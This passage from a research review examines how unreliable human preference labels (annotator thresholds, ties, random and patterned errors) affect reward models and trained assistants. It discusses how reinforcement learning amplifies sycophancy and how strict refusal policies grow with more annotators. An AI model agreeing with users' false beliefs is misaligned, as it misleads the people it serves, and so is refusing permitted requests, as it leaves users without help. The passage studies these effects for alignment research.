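*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that picking a single winner hides valid alternatives. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two people accepted more than one of the responses. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, an assistant could answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

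Their result is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it may appear. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. But the result does show that a response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable, and a fixed order of criteria hides that too.

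There is little direct evidence on how much rules improve agreement. NVIDIA clarified its HelpSteer2 guidelines and filtered the annotations at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement came from the guidelines. Rules also can't correct annotators' perceptions. If longer answers seem more factual to annotators, telling them to prioritise factual accuracy could make them favour long answers even more.

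A fixed order of criteria is easiest to defend where the developer wouldn't let users choose anyway. Few people would want an assistant to invent facts because some annotators like confident answers. A fixed order is much harder to justify for tone, length or formatting, where a user who disagrees with it isn't mistaken. Developers who set an order could have annotators label a few hundred random pairs without it, then with it. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how many choices the order changed, and whose.

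## Different thresholds, and pairs in which both responses are bad

Annotators can notice the same faults in a response and still disagree about how much those faults matter. Yeh and colleagues cite an HH-RLHF conversation about a new city, where a demanding annotator would call both answers useless and a lenient one would find the first slightly better. In another pair, neither response gives effective tips for cooling down, but an annotator might still like the wording of one.

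A threshold is the point on a criterion at which a person starts to call a response acceptable, harmful or useless. Different thresholds were the most common explanation (37%) for the pairs on which the HH-RLHF auditors disagreed. In most of these cases, at least one auditor answered "both good" or "both bad", and the rest preferred one response.

### The threshold model

Suppose everyone agrees on how severe the faults in each response are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Annotator j has a personal cut-off, c_j, and finds response i unacceptable if its severity, s_i, is above that cut-off:

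s_i > c_j

In this invented case, response A has a severity of 3 and response B a severity of 5:

| | Strict annotator (cut-off 2) | Middle annotator (cut-off 4) | Lenient annotator (cut-off 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Response B | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Answer if "both" options exist | Both bad | A is better | Both good |
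| Forced choice, judging only acceptability | Arbitrary | A is better | Arbitrary |
| Forced choice, comparing severity | A is better | A is better | A is better |

With the "both" options, the three annotators give three different answers, although they agree exactly on how severe each response's faults are. Without those options, the middle annotator still has a reason to choose A, but the other two don't if they care only about whether a response is acceptable. If those two choose at random, a majority vote will favour B a quarter of the time, and a single label from an annotator picked at random will favour B a third of the time.

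In the last row of the table, annotators who have to say which response is less harmful should all choose A, whatever their cut-offs, if the difference is easy to see. Different thresholds therefore make comparisons arbitrary mainly when the difference is small or when annotators stop comparing once a response has passed or failed.

Real annotators also perceive severity differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater a perception function, which converts an item's underlying severity into the severity that rater sees. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish someone who sees a fault as more serious from someone who tolerates less, so in practice "threshold" usually covers both.

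### Thresholds that change over time

A person's threshold can also change. On Arena, voters who compare two anonymous models can pick a winner, call a tie or answer "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. They assume that a voter answers "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below the voter's threshold.

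Voters chose "both are bad" in 17% of votes on average, and that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so voters did not change their minds about which model was better.

The same voters became stricter over time, and people who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. Closer reading would have the same effect, since voters who notice more flaws are harder to satisfy. Harder questions could also explain some of the rise. The researchers controlled for difficulty, but they had to use tags from a language model because the data did not include the prompts. They also identified voters by IP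 address, so one "voter" may be a whole household or office.

Whatever the cause, a "both are bad" label from 2023 doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from 2024. Labels for which response is better seem to become outdated more slowly.

### How judgments of harm vary between people

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. The conversations' writers had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

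Safety experts at Google had judged the same conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. We would expect such a lopsided split if the experts mostly had a lower cut-off for harm. A difference in cut-offs alone can't explain the 4%, because a stricter judge should reject everything that a more lenient one rejects. The experts also wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd knew less well. The crowd's leniency is still striking, because the researchers counted a rating as unsafe if the person answered "yes" to any of 16 questions.

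*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes one of these conversations, in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Nine of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters. The groups are small, and the conversation was chosen as an illustration. It is also unclear whether the raters differed in their cut-offs. Some may not have thought of racist killings when they read the phrase, so the reply would have seemed less severe to them.

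Ratings of AI-generated images show similar differences. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that age, gender and ethnicity all had statistically significant effects on how harmful people found an image. Participants rated how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it. Someone who answers "not at all" for themselves and "very" for others probably understood the image but has a high threshold for calling an image harmful.

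The 100 people who rated the PluriHarms prompts from 0 to 100 were told that a question about the weather in Seattle was a 0 and a request for help with child trafficking was a 100. They used their own values to rate everything in between. Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about prompts written to be moderately to highly harmful, such as a question about what academic literature records on self-harm. The threshold model predicts less disagreement at the extremes, where a prompt is on the same side of almost everyone's cut-off. The limits of the scale probably also explain part of the pattern.

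Prompt features, such as a threat to children or a risk of self-harm, explained about 27% of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These tendencies are usually too weak to predict an individual annotator's threshold well.

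### Telling a strict annotator from a careless one

An unusual threshold and careless use of the scale can both make an annotator disagree with everyone else. The difference shows in the order of their ratings. Here three invented annotators rate six responses from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), with the mildest response first:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
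| Strict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Careless | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If a developer counts every rating of 2 or more as "harmful", the strict and lenient annotators disagree on three of the six responses. The careless annotator disagrees with the lenient one on only two, so a simple agreement rate makes the careless annotator look more reliable than the strict one. But the careless annotator rates the milder response as more harmful in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, while the strict and lenient annotators never do.

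Mishra and colleagues developed two measures based on this idea, and a strict rater can do well on both. Both need a reference, such as experts' verdicts or the other raters' scores. The first measures whether the share of items that the reference calls unsafe rises with each step of the rater's scale. The second measures how well the rater's scores separate safe items from unsafe ones.

The results depend heavily on what the ratings are compared with. Mishra and colleagues compared raters' judgments of AI-generated images with experts' verdicts and with the rest of the crowd's ratings. In the comparison with experts, groups of Latino and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure, although they separated safe and unsafe images about as well as other groups. In the comparison with the crowd, groups of Black raters did worst on both measures, but these raters may well have been responding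 to harms that most of the crowd missed. Mishra and colleagues therefore advise against using low scores to exclude a group.

Some carelessness is easier to detect. The DICES researchers looked for people who worked suspiciously fast relative to the median of 120 seconds, and for people who gave every conversation the same label. The second check is fair only if the items vary enough, since a very lenient person could honestly accept 20 mild responses in a row. In DICES, experts classed over 40% of the conversations as benign and about a fifth as extreme, so no plausible threshold would give them all the same label.

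Repeating items also helps distinguish a settled threshold from carelessness. An annotator with a settled threshold should mostly change their answer on items close to it, whereas a careless one will also do so on items that are plainly harmless or plainly dangerous.

### Disagreement over refusals

A refusal is often the safest response and the least useful one, so whether annotators prefer it can depend on their threshold for harm. In one MultiPref pair, the user asked what to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other took up the idea enthusiastically. An annotator will see the refusal as a failure to help unless they consider the request dangerous, in which case they will object to the enthusiasm.

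Annotators also disagree about which of two refusals is better. When a MultiPref user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologised and said the assumption was wrong. Annotators probably differ over tone, and over whether a blunt correction is honest or preachy. A harm threshold probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because few people would call either response harmful.

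Zhang and colleagues tested how a language model judges refusals that divide people. When human annotators disagreed about whether to answer or refuse, the model preferred the answer 68% of the time, preferred the refusal 18% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. When it compared two refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated the assistant's inability to comply won only 22%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge should treat contested pairs as ties. A developer who used a model like this to settle human disputes over refusals would get consistent labels, but they would mostly reflect the model's own threshold for refusing and the style of refusal it prefers.

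A cautious developer might instead have the model refuse whenever any annotator objects to complying. That effectively adopts the strictest annotator's threshold, and the policy becomes stricter as more people label each request. If each person independently has a 10% chance of objecting, at least one of four people will object 34% of the time, and at least one of ten will object 65% of the time.

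### When neither response is acceptable

In one HH-RLHF pair, the user wants help with a burglary and both responses give usable advice. Harmful suggestions like these accounted for 39% of the cases that most auditors called "both bad", and misinformation or irrelevance for another 36%.

These pairs were especially common in the harmless part of the dataset, where all eight reward models in the committee agreed with the human label on only 22% of pairs, compared with 42% in the helpful part. Yeh and colleagues attribute the lower agreement partly to pairs with two poor responses, because a reward model, like the original annotators, can't reject both.

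They go too far in arguing that nobody has a justifiable basis for calling one of two harmful responses less harmful. Detailed instructions would help a burglar more than a vague suggestion, so an annotator who labels the instructions more harmful has made a meaningful comparison. But when the two responses are about equally dangerous, the choice is arbitrary.

A forced choice records all of these judgments the same way. The dataset doesn't show whether the annotator compared the responses carefully or just clicked something to get to the next pair. It also doesn't show when the chosen response was unacceptable, so vague advice on burglary gets the same label as a good bread recipe chosen over a mediocre one.

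### Answer formats

The interface determines which of these judgments an annotator can express:

| Format | Example | What the annotator can't record |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | HH-RLHF as released | How much better the chosen response is, or whether either is acceptable |
| Graded strength without a tie | HH-RLHF as collected | That neither response is better |
| Graded strength with a tie | MultiPref | Whether tied responses are both good or both bad |
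| A, B, tie or "both are bad" | Arena | Which of two bad responses is less bad |
| A, B, "both good" or "both bad" | The audit by Yeh and colleagues | Which of two good or two bad responses is better |
| Graded strength plus "neither response is valid" | HelpSteer3-Preference | That two acceptable responses are equally good |

Annotators who grade how strongly they prefer a response also need a threshold for when "slightly better" becomes "better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, scores for general, science and programming prompts clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while scores for multilingual prompts clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company managing the first three groups may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments than the company managing the multilingual group did. Easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference,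 because the models' answers to them may have been more alike.

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines reserve the option "neither response is valid" for egregious cases, and the researchers removed a pair if even one of its three to five annotators chose it. This keeps bad pairs out, but it again lets the strictest annotator decide whether a pair is kept.

### Preference models with ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, apply to language models. If d is response A's score minus response B's, then

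P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + d))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter α represents how large a difference must be before a judge notices it. If α is 0, ties never happen and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry's.

Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to ln 3, or about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If response A scores 2 points higher than response B, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25% of the time. When the label is a tie, the training loss is about 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.40 if they differ by 2 points, so training pulls the two scores together.

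Davidson's rival model (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that only Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula for the comparisons that produce a winner. With a lead of 2 points, A wins 88% of those comparisons under Davidson's model and 94% under Rao and Kupper's.

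Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both tie models on translation and summarisation. Adding nearly equal pairs to ordinary DPO training, with one response marked as the winner, made the results worse. Marking the same pairs as ties and training with either tie model avoided this loss. These results support recording ties as ties. However, the researchers mostly created the ties by picking responses with similar automatic scores, so the experiments don't show how well the models handle people's own tie votes.

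Neither model can represent "both bad", because each depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Two excellent responses are therefore as likely to tie as two terrible ones with the same score difference. To distinguish these cases, a model needs an absolute standard, like the acceptance threshold that Chen, Zheng and Zhu use for Arena votes.

### Whether extra options let annotators avoid hard choices

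Some developers leave out the tie option because they worry that annotators will use it to avoid thinking. A forced choice can also reveal weak preferences. If 60 out of 100 people lean slightly towards A, a forced choice will show the lean, while a form with a tie option may record 100 ties.

Ties and "both are bad" account for over a third of the Arena votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys also changes the results dramatically. But people may choose such an option out of laziness or because they really have no opinion, and these results don't distinguish between the two.

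*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in 106,000 Arena votes, draws were hardly more common between evenly matched models, which suggests that voters don't use them mainly to avoid close calls. Draws were about 37% more likely than other outcomes to be on very easy questions, and about 35% more likely to be on highly objective ones. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy factual question correctly, and a voter who then chooses a draw isn't avoiding a decision. The evidence is indirect, since evenly matched models can still give very different answers to a particular question. Draws make up 30% to 40% of the datasets, so the researchers probably counted "both are bad" votes as draws, which may hide differences between those votes and ordinary ties.

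As "both are bad" votes rose on Arena, they replaced votes for a winner, not ties. If voters had been using the option to skip the closest comparisons, the remaining comparisons should have been easier, and the stronger model should have won a larger share of them. Its share stayed flat in 2024, which suggests that the rise came mostly from higher standards, although it doesn't show why people used the option in the first place.

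In the HH-RLHF audit, people who chose one of the "both" options almost always explained why in detail. But they were members of the research group, and crowdworkers paid per pair have more reason to choose whichever answer is fastest. Requiring a written reason for every answer, including a clear winner, would at least stop ties from saving time.

A better objection is that extra options create new disagreements. In an earlier example, 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a winner. Some annotators may have seen the same small difference and disagreed only about whether it was worth mentioning. Developers and auditors can avoid much of this by asking separately which response is better and whether each one is acceptable. The extra questions take time, so they make most sense for safety data and other prompts where both responses are often bad.

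## What unreliable labels do to the trained model

The damage from unreliable labels depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how many there are. Random errors mostly make a reward model's predictions less certain, while errors that correlate with some feature of the responses, such as length or a confident tone, train it to reward that feature.

### Random flips

Suppose every label has the same chance, ε, of recording the wrong response. If a share p of people prefer response A, the share of labels that favour A is

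(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, and each label is wrong with probability ε, then A gets a fraction p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε of the labels. The first term covers people who prefer A and whose labels are right, and the second covers people who prefer B and whose labels are wrong. If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, A gets 74% of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels estimates the reward gap between A and B as ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, instead of the true ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

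A still comes first, because flips only pull its share towards one half:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The order stays the same as long as ε is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above that the order reverses.

Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. With 20% flips:

| Share who prefer A | Share of labels for A | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
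| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Unreliable labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A response that 99% of people reject ends up scoring only a little lower than one that 90% reject, which is a problem if the first is dangerous and the second merely dull. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could compensate by halving β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, but uneven shrinkage is harder to undo.

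Flips also increase the number of labels needed to detect a slight preference, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. This is roughly 3 times as many labels at 20% flips, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A large dataset can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise, but its usefulness falls sharply as the flip rate nears 50%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its scaling law still described the results when 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

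### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs, the wrong answer sounds more confident than the right one. Annotators choose the wrong answer in 60% of those pairs and never make a mistake elsewhere. Only 12% of all labels are wrong, but within the affected pairs most labels favour the wrong answer, so a reward model that recognises such pairs will score it higher. The error rate ε has to stay below one half for each kind of pair, and a low average over the dataset doesn't guarantee that.

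*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines the Skywork collection for patterns like this. Developers use the collection, which combines human and model-generated labels, to train many public reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, a response with lists beat one without them 65.5% of the time, and a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time.

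The researchers then rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, and compared the choices of four reward models trained on the collection with those of people, who judged 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and more than half of those testing vagueness. Across all five features (the others were length, lists and flattery), the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

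The results for jargon fit that conclusion, but the size of the conflict between people and the models is uncertain because people could answer "tie" and the models could not. A tie counted as a conflict whenever the model picked the rewritten response. Lists are a poor example of amplification because the models picked the version with lists about 90% of the time and people picked it about as often.

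### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held back from training. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. If the test labels are randomly flipped at the same rate ε as the training labels, a perfect model will match only the correct ones, so its accuracy will be 1 − ε, or 80% if 20% of the labels are flipped.

Flipped labels also make improvements look smaller. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that picks the better response 90% of the time agrees with 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A model that picks it 80% of the time agrees with 68%, so a ten-point improvement looks like six.

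This ceiling can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree with one another. For instance, if annotators agree 73% of the time and disagree only because of independent mistakes, a perfect model matches 84% of the labels.

Some of the low accuracies reported for HH-RLHF look less poor given how often people disagree with its labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowdworkers judge pairs from the test set, and they picked the response labeled "chosen" 56.1% of the time. A small reward model trained on the dataset reached about 67% on the full test set, but it had the advantage of learning the original annotators' habits, including the bad ones.

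The worse model can score higher on a test set with patterned errors. In the example with confident wrong answers, a model that always picks the right answer matches 88% of the labels, while one that picks the confident wrong answer in every affected pair matches 92%.

### Flipped labels and reward models

The simplest way to study label noise is to flip some labels on purpose and train on the result. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, with four datasets and reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. It reports that performance hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy.

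The share of accuracy a model keeps makes it look more robust than it is, because guessing alone scores 50%. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, it has kept 89% of its accuracy but lost 40% of its advantage over guessing. HH-RLHF had the lowest figure, 79%.

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the arithmetic implies. This happened faster for HH-RLHF than for most of the other datasets, and they suspect that its labels were noisier to begin with. Existing errors add to injected ones, but not one for one, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 15% of labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels brings the error rate to 36%.

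Wu flipped up to half of the HH-RLHF training labels and left the test set unchanged. For the smaller of two reward models, test accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, which has 2 billion parameters.

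A smaller gap is mostly the right response to noisier labels, though Wu presents the contrast as hidden damage that developers would miss if they watched only accuracy. By the formula above, a gap that reflects a 70% preference should halve when about 24% of labels are flipped, which lies between the two measured figures. Shen and colleagues found that, on one dataset, their models' confidence matched their accuracy better after 30% of labels were flipped than before.

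Two of Wu's other results are more worrying. With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model's ranking reversed on 11% of test pairs, although its accuracy hardly changed. Some of those reversals probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The models also relied more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. This is probably because length is a simple signal that can still be learned from noisy labels, while subtler qualities need more labels to learn. Scores tended to rise with length even with 50% flipped, when the labels contained no information, so part of this tendency must come from the network itself.

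Noise percentages are not always comparable between papers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models scored 0.804 on RewardBench with 25% of labels corrupted, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532, close to chance, with 100%. The corrupted labels in that experiment were arbitrary, so about half of them were still correct. Corrupting 50% of labels this way is therefore about the same as flipping 25% of them.

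### Flipped labels and the finished assistant

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label noise affects the trained assistant, which a reward model's accuracy doesn't show. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used them to label pairs of summaries and dialogue replies, and added between 5% and 50% noise. They then trained a smaller model on each version with DPO and counted how often the large reward model scored its answers above the untrained model's.

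Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half of the comparisons even at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. We would expect this late, steep decline from the number of labels needed to outweigh the flipped ones.

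More recent results look worse. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested six methods meant to cope with unreliable labels, using each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AI feedback with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped. For four of the methods, the win rate against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data fell from 47–52% at 5% flips to 27–39% at 30% flips. The other two stayed at 55% or above. The test had only 80 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but most of the declines are too large to be chance.

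Wu tested a step in between, called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the shrinking gaps do no harm by themselves. The benefit of choosing among more answers, as measured by the reward model trained on the original labels, declined as the share of flipped labels increased, and was zero at 50%. The corrupted reward model's own scores still rose with the number of answers. This would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising score therefore isn't evidence of better answers.

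All three experiments used reward models to judge the final answers. The design in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* would be more convincing. LMArena used each of nine reward models to train a separate assistant from the same starting model, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the assistants without knowing which was which. Repeating this with versions of one reward model trained at different noise rates would show how much of the damage users notice.

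### Why random flips are a poor stand-in

In all of these experiments except some of Gao and colleagues', wrong labels were as likely for obvious pairs as for difficult ones. But real errors and disagreements are concentrated in ambiguous pairs. Pan and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise, because the chance of error varies with the prompt and response. They show that where this chance is high, wrong labels dominate training and the model fits them instead of the true preference.

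The same overall error rate can do different amounts of damage depending on how the errors are distributed. If 20% of all labels are wrong at random, a model with enough data can still learn to rank every pair correctly. Suppose instead that 5% are wrong in the easiest two-thirds of pairs and 50% in the hardest third. The overall rate is still 20%, but the labels on the hardest third carry no information about which response is better. A model that ranks all the other pairs correctly will still have to guess on these, so it will be right on about 83% of all pairs.

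Errors on close pairs may hardly matter, because neither response is much worse than the other. Gao and colleagues' results partly support this. Two of their three kinds of noise affected close pairs more often, and all three did similar harm at the same overall rate. But an ambiguous pair isn't always a close one, since different annotators can clearly prefer opposite responses.

Wu's results suggest the opposite of Gao's. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The test was extreme because Wu reversed every close pair, while real annotators would label many of them correctly. But that can't fully explain the damage, because Wu also reversed every clear pair, with much less effect.

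Two other projects found that flipping doubtful labels can help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preference strength harmed the reward model, and that flipping their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with, and a DPO model trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals. These experiments have the advantage of using errors that people really made, but they can't show whether the flips corrected mistakes or just removed minority preferences, because either would make the labels more consistent and easier to learn.

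Simulating noise by flipping labels also assumes that every pair has a correct label. When two annotators disagree because they want different things or imagine different users, the disagreement is not a labeling error, and the reward model learns an average over people and contexts.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models handle real disagreement. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. They then recorded, for about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher:

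| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Annotators diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Annotators clearly prefer opposite responses | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models favoured one response almost as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. With MultiPref's majority labels, they favoured one slightly more strongly when people disagreed. Their preferences were weaker for ties, presumably because tied responses tend to be similar. Contested responses often differ a lot, for instance in length, so a model that has learned which differences most people like can still strongly favour one response.

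Majority labels explain part of this, since a vote of three to one looks the same as a unanimous one in the training data. Training on every label preserves the difference, but it mainly lowered the models' confidence on all pairs. A probability of 0.66 is reasonable for a contested pair, because a three-to-one split would justify 0.75 and an even split 0.50, but it is too low for a pair on which nobody disagrees. The models trained on all labels therefore couldn't distinguish contested pairs from the others, though they weren't especially overconfident about the contested ones.

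Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses indicates that annotators disagreed about which was better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the standard models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models did no better. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response were better at detecting disagreement.

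The standard models all matched 64% to 68% of individual annotators' labels. The maximum possible accuracy is low because when four annotators split evenly on a pair, no model can match more than half of their labels.

### Language-model judges on contested pairs

The way a language-model judge compares responses can influence which version of an assistant a developer releases. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

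The judge's preference for answers over refusals on MultiPref also appeared in WildBench. WildBench's own judge preferred the answer on all 21 contested prompts that involved this choice. Six other contested prompts were unclear, and for each, at least one assistant asked what the user meant. The clarifying question lost in five of the six.

Six cases are too few to prove much, but a larger test on unclear prompts gave a similar result. The judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, and responses that covered several possible meanings 8.48. Some users would share that preference, because they get something useful without having to reply. The bias matters most to developers who have deliberately trained an assistant to ask questions or to refuse contested requests, because the judge will tend to mark that assistant down however good its training labels were.

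### How training magnifies a small bias

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in the reward model into a strong habit in the assistant. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect for sycophancy, meaning here the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common if the starting model's responses that show it tend to get higher rewards than those that don't.

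A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and annotators prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.5 higher. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β). With β at 0.5, the assistant agrees 54% of the time. With the same labels and β at 0.1, it agrees more than 98% of the time. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

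Real scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so strong optimisation can favour agreement even when agreeing answers have the lower average score, if a few of them score very high. Shapira and colleagues therefore had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of a set of factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, having more answers to pick from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. An assistant was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

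This is good evidence that a biased reward model leads to a biased assistant. It is weaker evidence that human labels caused the bias, because the researchers didn't vary the labels. They do suggest a way to test this, because they expect the bias to be stronger when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses. That person may hold a mistaken belief and reward an answer that confirms it. The HH-RLHF annotators worked this way, so one could have other people label a sample of the same conversations, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare how biased the two models are.

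## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

An auditor who knows why a label is unreliable can correct it, remove the pair, or keep the label and record more about the person who gave it. Each remedy helps with some causes and makes others worse.

| Cause | Remedy | What the wrong remedy does |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator mistake | Correct the label, or remove it if nobody can establish the right answer | Treating the mistake as a personal taste trains the assistant to repeat it for that user |
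| Missing context | Add the context to the prompt and collect new labels | A majority vote gives every user the answer that suits the most common one |
| Different criteria | Record what each annotator values, and fit separate scores for groups or users | Flipping the minority's labels makes a divided group look unanimous |
| Different thresholds | Keep each person's ratings and model the cut-offs, or set one cut-off openly | Dropping annotators who often disagree moves the cut-off without anyone deciding to move it |
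| Two bad responses | Remove the pair, or write a better response and label the new pair | Flipping the label rewards the other bad response |
| No settled preference | Reword the question, or give the label less weight | A model of individual users learns chance choices as if they were tastes |

Removing a pair with two bad responses takes little work, but it discards the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues found only about 12% of the chosen responses in the harmless part of HH-RLHF acceptable, so removal alone would leave few good answers to dangerous requests for an assistant to learn from. Writing a better response takes more work per pair but keeps the prompt.

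### Source-Aware Cleaning

Reading all of HH-RLHF to find each label's cause would take far too long, so Yeh and colleagues turned their audit into rules that a program can apply. Their method, Source-Aware Cleaning, uses the votes of the eight reward models as a rough guide to the cause:

- If all eight models reject the human label, the program flips it, because the audit found most of the plain mistakes there.
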